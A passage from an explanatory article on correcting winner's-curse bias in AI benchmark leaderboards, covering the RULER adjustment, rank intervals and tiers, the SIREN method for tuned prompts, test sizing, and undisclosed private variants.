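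5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a score on fewer tasks is noisier.
6. Subtract the result from the published first-place score.

The same procedure gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. With N tasks in the benchmark and m in each draw, the adjustment for rank k is

√(m/N) × average of (score on drawn tasks − score on all tasks)

for whichever model ranks k in each draw. In effect, the full benchmark plays the part of the truth and each draw plays the part of a benchmark. The organiser knows the full score, so it can measure how far each draw's winner exceeded it.

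Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark holds matters when models are close. If one of two equally good models leads by luck, full-sized draws of 500 tasks will largely reproduce that lead. Smaller draws are noisier, so the two models change places more often, as equal models should. Draws that are too small, however, would make clearly different models look tied. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true levels were known, the winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average. RULER reduced this error to 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for the same method with full-sized draws.

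The draws also show how often each model lands at each rank. RULER cuts off the top and bottom 10% of each model's results to get an 80% rank interval. It then works down the list, adding models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. Models with intervals of 1–6 and 4–9 can share a tier, but a third model at 8–12 starts a new one because no rank lies in all three intervals, even though 8–12 overlaps with 4–9.

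RULER treats the set of models as fixed and the tasks as independent draws from the kind of work the benchmark represents. Task scores must be bounded, but different models' scores on the same task can be correlated in any way. The proof that RULER removes most of the bias also assumes that models fall into groups with exactly equal true levels and clear gaps between groups, which *SOTA or Luck?* calls an idealisation. When one model is clearly better, RULER can subtract too much. For two models with true rates of 50% and 60%, sorting adds almost no bias, but RULER still subtracts about 0.2 points on average.

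### The leaders on SWE-bench Verified

*SOTA or Luck?* applied RULER to the results on the now-retired SWE-bench Verified as they stood in February 2026. The leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model combined with agent software, and 500 tasks. These were the top four:

| Rank | Entry | Published score | Adjusted score | 80% rank interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
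| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |

The adjustment is 1.12 points for first place and smaller for second. The two leaders are tied, so each gets the average of those adjustments, 0.90 points. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries share the top tier because their rank intervals all include rank 6.

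The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, typically by 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Such small increases are a good reason to doubt many announcements of a new record, but they don't show that those seven were false. The previous record was also selected for being the highest score, so some of the inflation cancels when one record is compared with the next. A paired comparison of the two entries would be a better test.

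The size of the top tier depends heavily on the interval level and on how the organiser treats related tasks. Using 99% rank intervals increases it from 13 entries to 29. The 500 tasks also come from only 12 software projects, so they may not be independent. When the researchers let all the tasks from a project vary together, the top tier shrank to four entries, though the first-place adjustment rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. They treat this version as a stress test because there are so few projects. An organiser should make both choices before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever tier supports the conclusion it wants.

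### How well the correction works

To check RULER on real data, *SOTA or Luck?* randomly split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The first-place score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it, a reduction of about 70%. The reductions for second to fifth place were between 47% and 55%. These errors are larger than those of the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

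The correction worked less well on some of the smallest benchmarks. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, it reduced the average error from 7.8 points to 3.2. On Tau2 Airline, a customer-service benchmark also with 50 tasks, it turned an overstatement of 4.4 points into an understatement of 1.6. Removing the bias also leaves ordinary sampling error in place. In the simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so an adjusted score still needs a margin of error.

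On the full benchmarks, the first-place adjustment ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 points, and it exceeded 1 point in seven of the 14. A selection shows how little the number of models alone tells a reader:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | First-place adjustment (points) | Models in top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.1 | 5 |
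| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.9 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.1 | 2 |

A small correction to the score doesn't mean that the order is settled. WildBench needs hardly any correction, but its top two models are still too close to separate. Tau2 Telecom has few tasks but a clear leader, so luck had little effect on who came first.

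### Rank intervals with a stated guarantee

RULER's intervals describe the results of the draws, with no guarantee that all the intervals are correct at once. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that can provide that guarantee. The organiser tests every pair of models on their shared tasks, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, then counts how many rivals are significantly better and worse than each model. If two of a model's 19 rivals are significantly better and eleven are significantly worse, its true rank is between third and ninth.

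The guarantee can apply to each model separately or to the whole list. If 100 models each have a separate 95% interval, about five of the intervals will be wrong on average, whereas with a joint 95% guarantee the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. A buyer interested in one model needs only a separate interval, but an organiser publishing a full ranking should prefer joint intervals, even though they are wider.

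Some organisers post standings while tests are still running, and each look at the results is another chance to announce a false lead. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers a method that stays valid however often the organiser looks. After three-quarters of the questions in MMLU, the method had established 63% of the leads that the whole test would show among the top twenty models, compared with 51% for Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests. These leads are for the completed test, which are easier to establish than leads on new questions.

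### Scores for tuned prompts and settings

Developers also use automatic tuners to search for better versions of what surrounds a model, such as its instructions, its worked examples or the program that calls it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a way to report scores after such a search, called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation). It estimates how well a fixed rule for choosing among the surviving versions would do on new questions:

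1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of versions.
2. Take a pool of benchmark questions that the tuner didn't use, and split it in half at random.
3. Score every version on one half, and give higher-scoring versions more weight.
4. Score every version on the other half, and average those scores using the weights.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

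SIREN estimates its margin of error by randomly changing how much each question counts and recalculating, without running the tuner again. This accounts for chance in both halves, since a question can affect the weights as well as the final scores.

The main experiments covered 176 combinations of 11 open-weight models, two subjects (mathematics and law), two tuners and four search budgets. The best version's score differed from the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule by 1.85 points on average, while SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24. But that comparison favours SIREN. With the settings used, a version that scored 40% got only about 10% more weight than one that scored 30%, so the target was close to the shortlist's average, whereas a developer that will release the best-scoring version needs to know how good that version is.

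The two methods did about equally well when each was judged against its own target. The average error was 0.22 points for reporting the winner and 0.24 for SIREN, and each correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of the 176 cases. The shortlists had only six or ten versions and the pools had more than 1,000 questions, so luck probably had little effect.

SIREN has a clearer advantage after a large search on a small test. In the simulation with 50 equally good versions, its 95% intervals contained the true level in about 94% of trials, compared with 49% for the conventional interval around the winner. In the earlier example of two equally good systems, the one picked from 50 versions had a higher best score than the one picked from three 94% of the time. SIREN's intervals for the two systems overlapped in every trial, so it never produced a false winner. This is partly because any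 rule that requires separate intervals will produce fewer winners than one that only compares two scores.

The gradual weights help make the 95% intervals reliable. When the researchers instead gave all the weight to the top scorer, and the two best versions were close, the intervals contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time. With gradual weights, they contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. If each entrant will release only one version, it is simpler to register that version before a fresh test.

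SIREN also treats the finished search as fixed, so its margin doesn't account for the chance that another run of the tuner would produce a different shortlist.

### How many tasks a ranking needs

RULER's results also help an organiser plan the size of a test. If the leading models are closely matched, the number of tasks needed to keep the winner's average inflation within a chosen limit is roughly

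(winning gap / tolerated error)²

The winning gap is the first-place adjustment multiplied by the square root of the number of tasks used to calculate it. For SWE-bench Verified, the gap is 1.12 × √500, or about 25 points. Limiting the inflation to 1 point requires about 630 tasks, and limiting it to half a point requires about 2,520.

LiveBench's instruction-following test has a winning gap of about 27 points, not much more than SWE-bench Verified's. Its adjustment is much larger mainly because it has a tenth as many tasks. About 745 tasks would reduce the adjustment to 1 point. These figures apply if the models and the type of task stay the same. If more developers enter models close to the leader, the winning gap grows and the test needs more tasks.

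Ranking models reliably can take more tasks than correcting their scores. In the earlier example of two models on 500 tasks, one model succeeded where the other failed on 14% of the tasks. At that rate, a true lead of 2 points equals two standard errors only with about 1,400 tasks, and a lead of 1 point needs about 5,600. An organiser that can't collect that many good tasks should publish tiers without ranking the models within them.

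### Tests that nobody reported

All these methods correct only for selection among results that the organiser has. RULER starts from a table with one column for each published model. If a developer tested 27 near-identical variants and entered only the best, the table lacks the other 26, so RULER corrects for competition between the published models but not among the variants. In the earlier 500-task example, luck added about 1.8 points to the score of the best of 27 variants, twice what RULER subtracted from the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified. SIREN has the same weakness if a developer has already used the supposedly fresh questions to choose its shortlist.

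An outsider can still calculate how many hidden variants it would take for luck to explain a lead. If the variants' errors are independent, a lead that a single variant would have a 1% chance of getting by luck is no longer significant at the 5% level once the developer has tested more than five variants. A lead with a 0.1% chance remains significant for up to 51. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) extends this idea to variants with correlated errors. A lead can then remain significant with more variants, because they give the developer fewer distinct chances at a lucky score.

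The answer depends on a correlation that outsiders can't observe. In one family of models that Yang and Chen examined, the correlation between overall scores was 0.46 if the uncertainty came from the choice of questions and 0.92 if it came from the choice of subjects. By the earlier formula, luck would add about 2.6 times as much in the first case. Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the model ranked just below it. Even assuming no hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support.

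Their method shows how many private tests a lead could withstand, but not how many took place. Only the developer or the organiser can supply that number, so it belongs beside the score. A published score should state:

- the raw score, the adjusted score and the number of tasks or votes behind them
- the rank interval and tier, with the confidence level and the treatment of related tasks
- the lead over the nearest rivals on shared tasks, with its own interval
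- how many variants the developer tested privately and how it chose this one, or "not disclosed"
- which questions the developer used for tuning and which ones produced the score
- the exact model, prompt and software tested, and the date of the test
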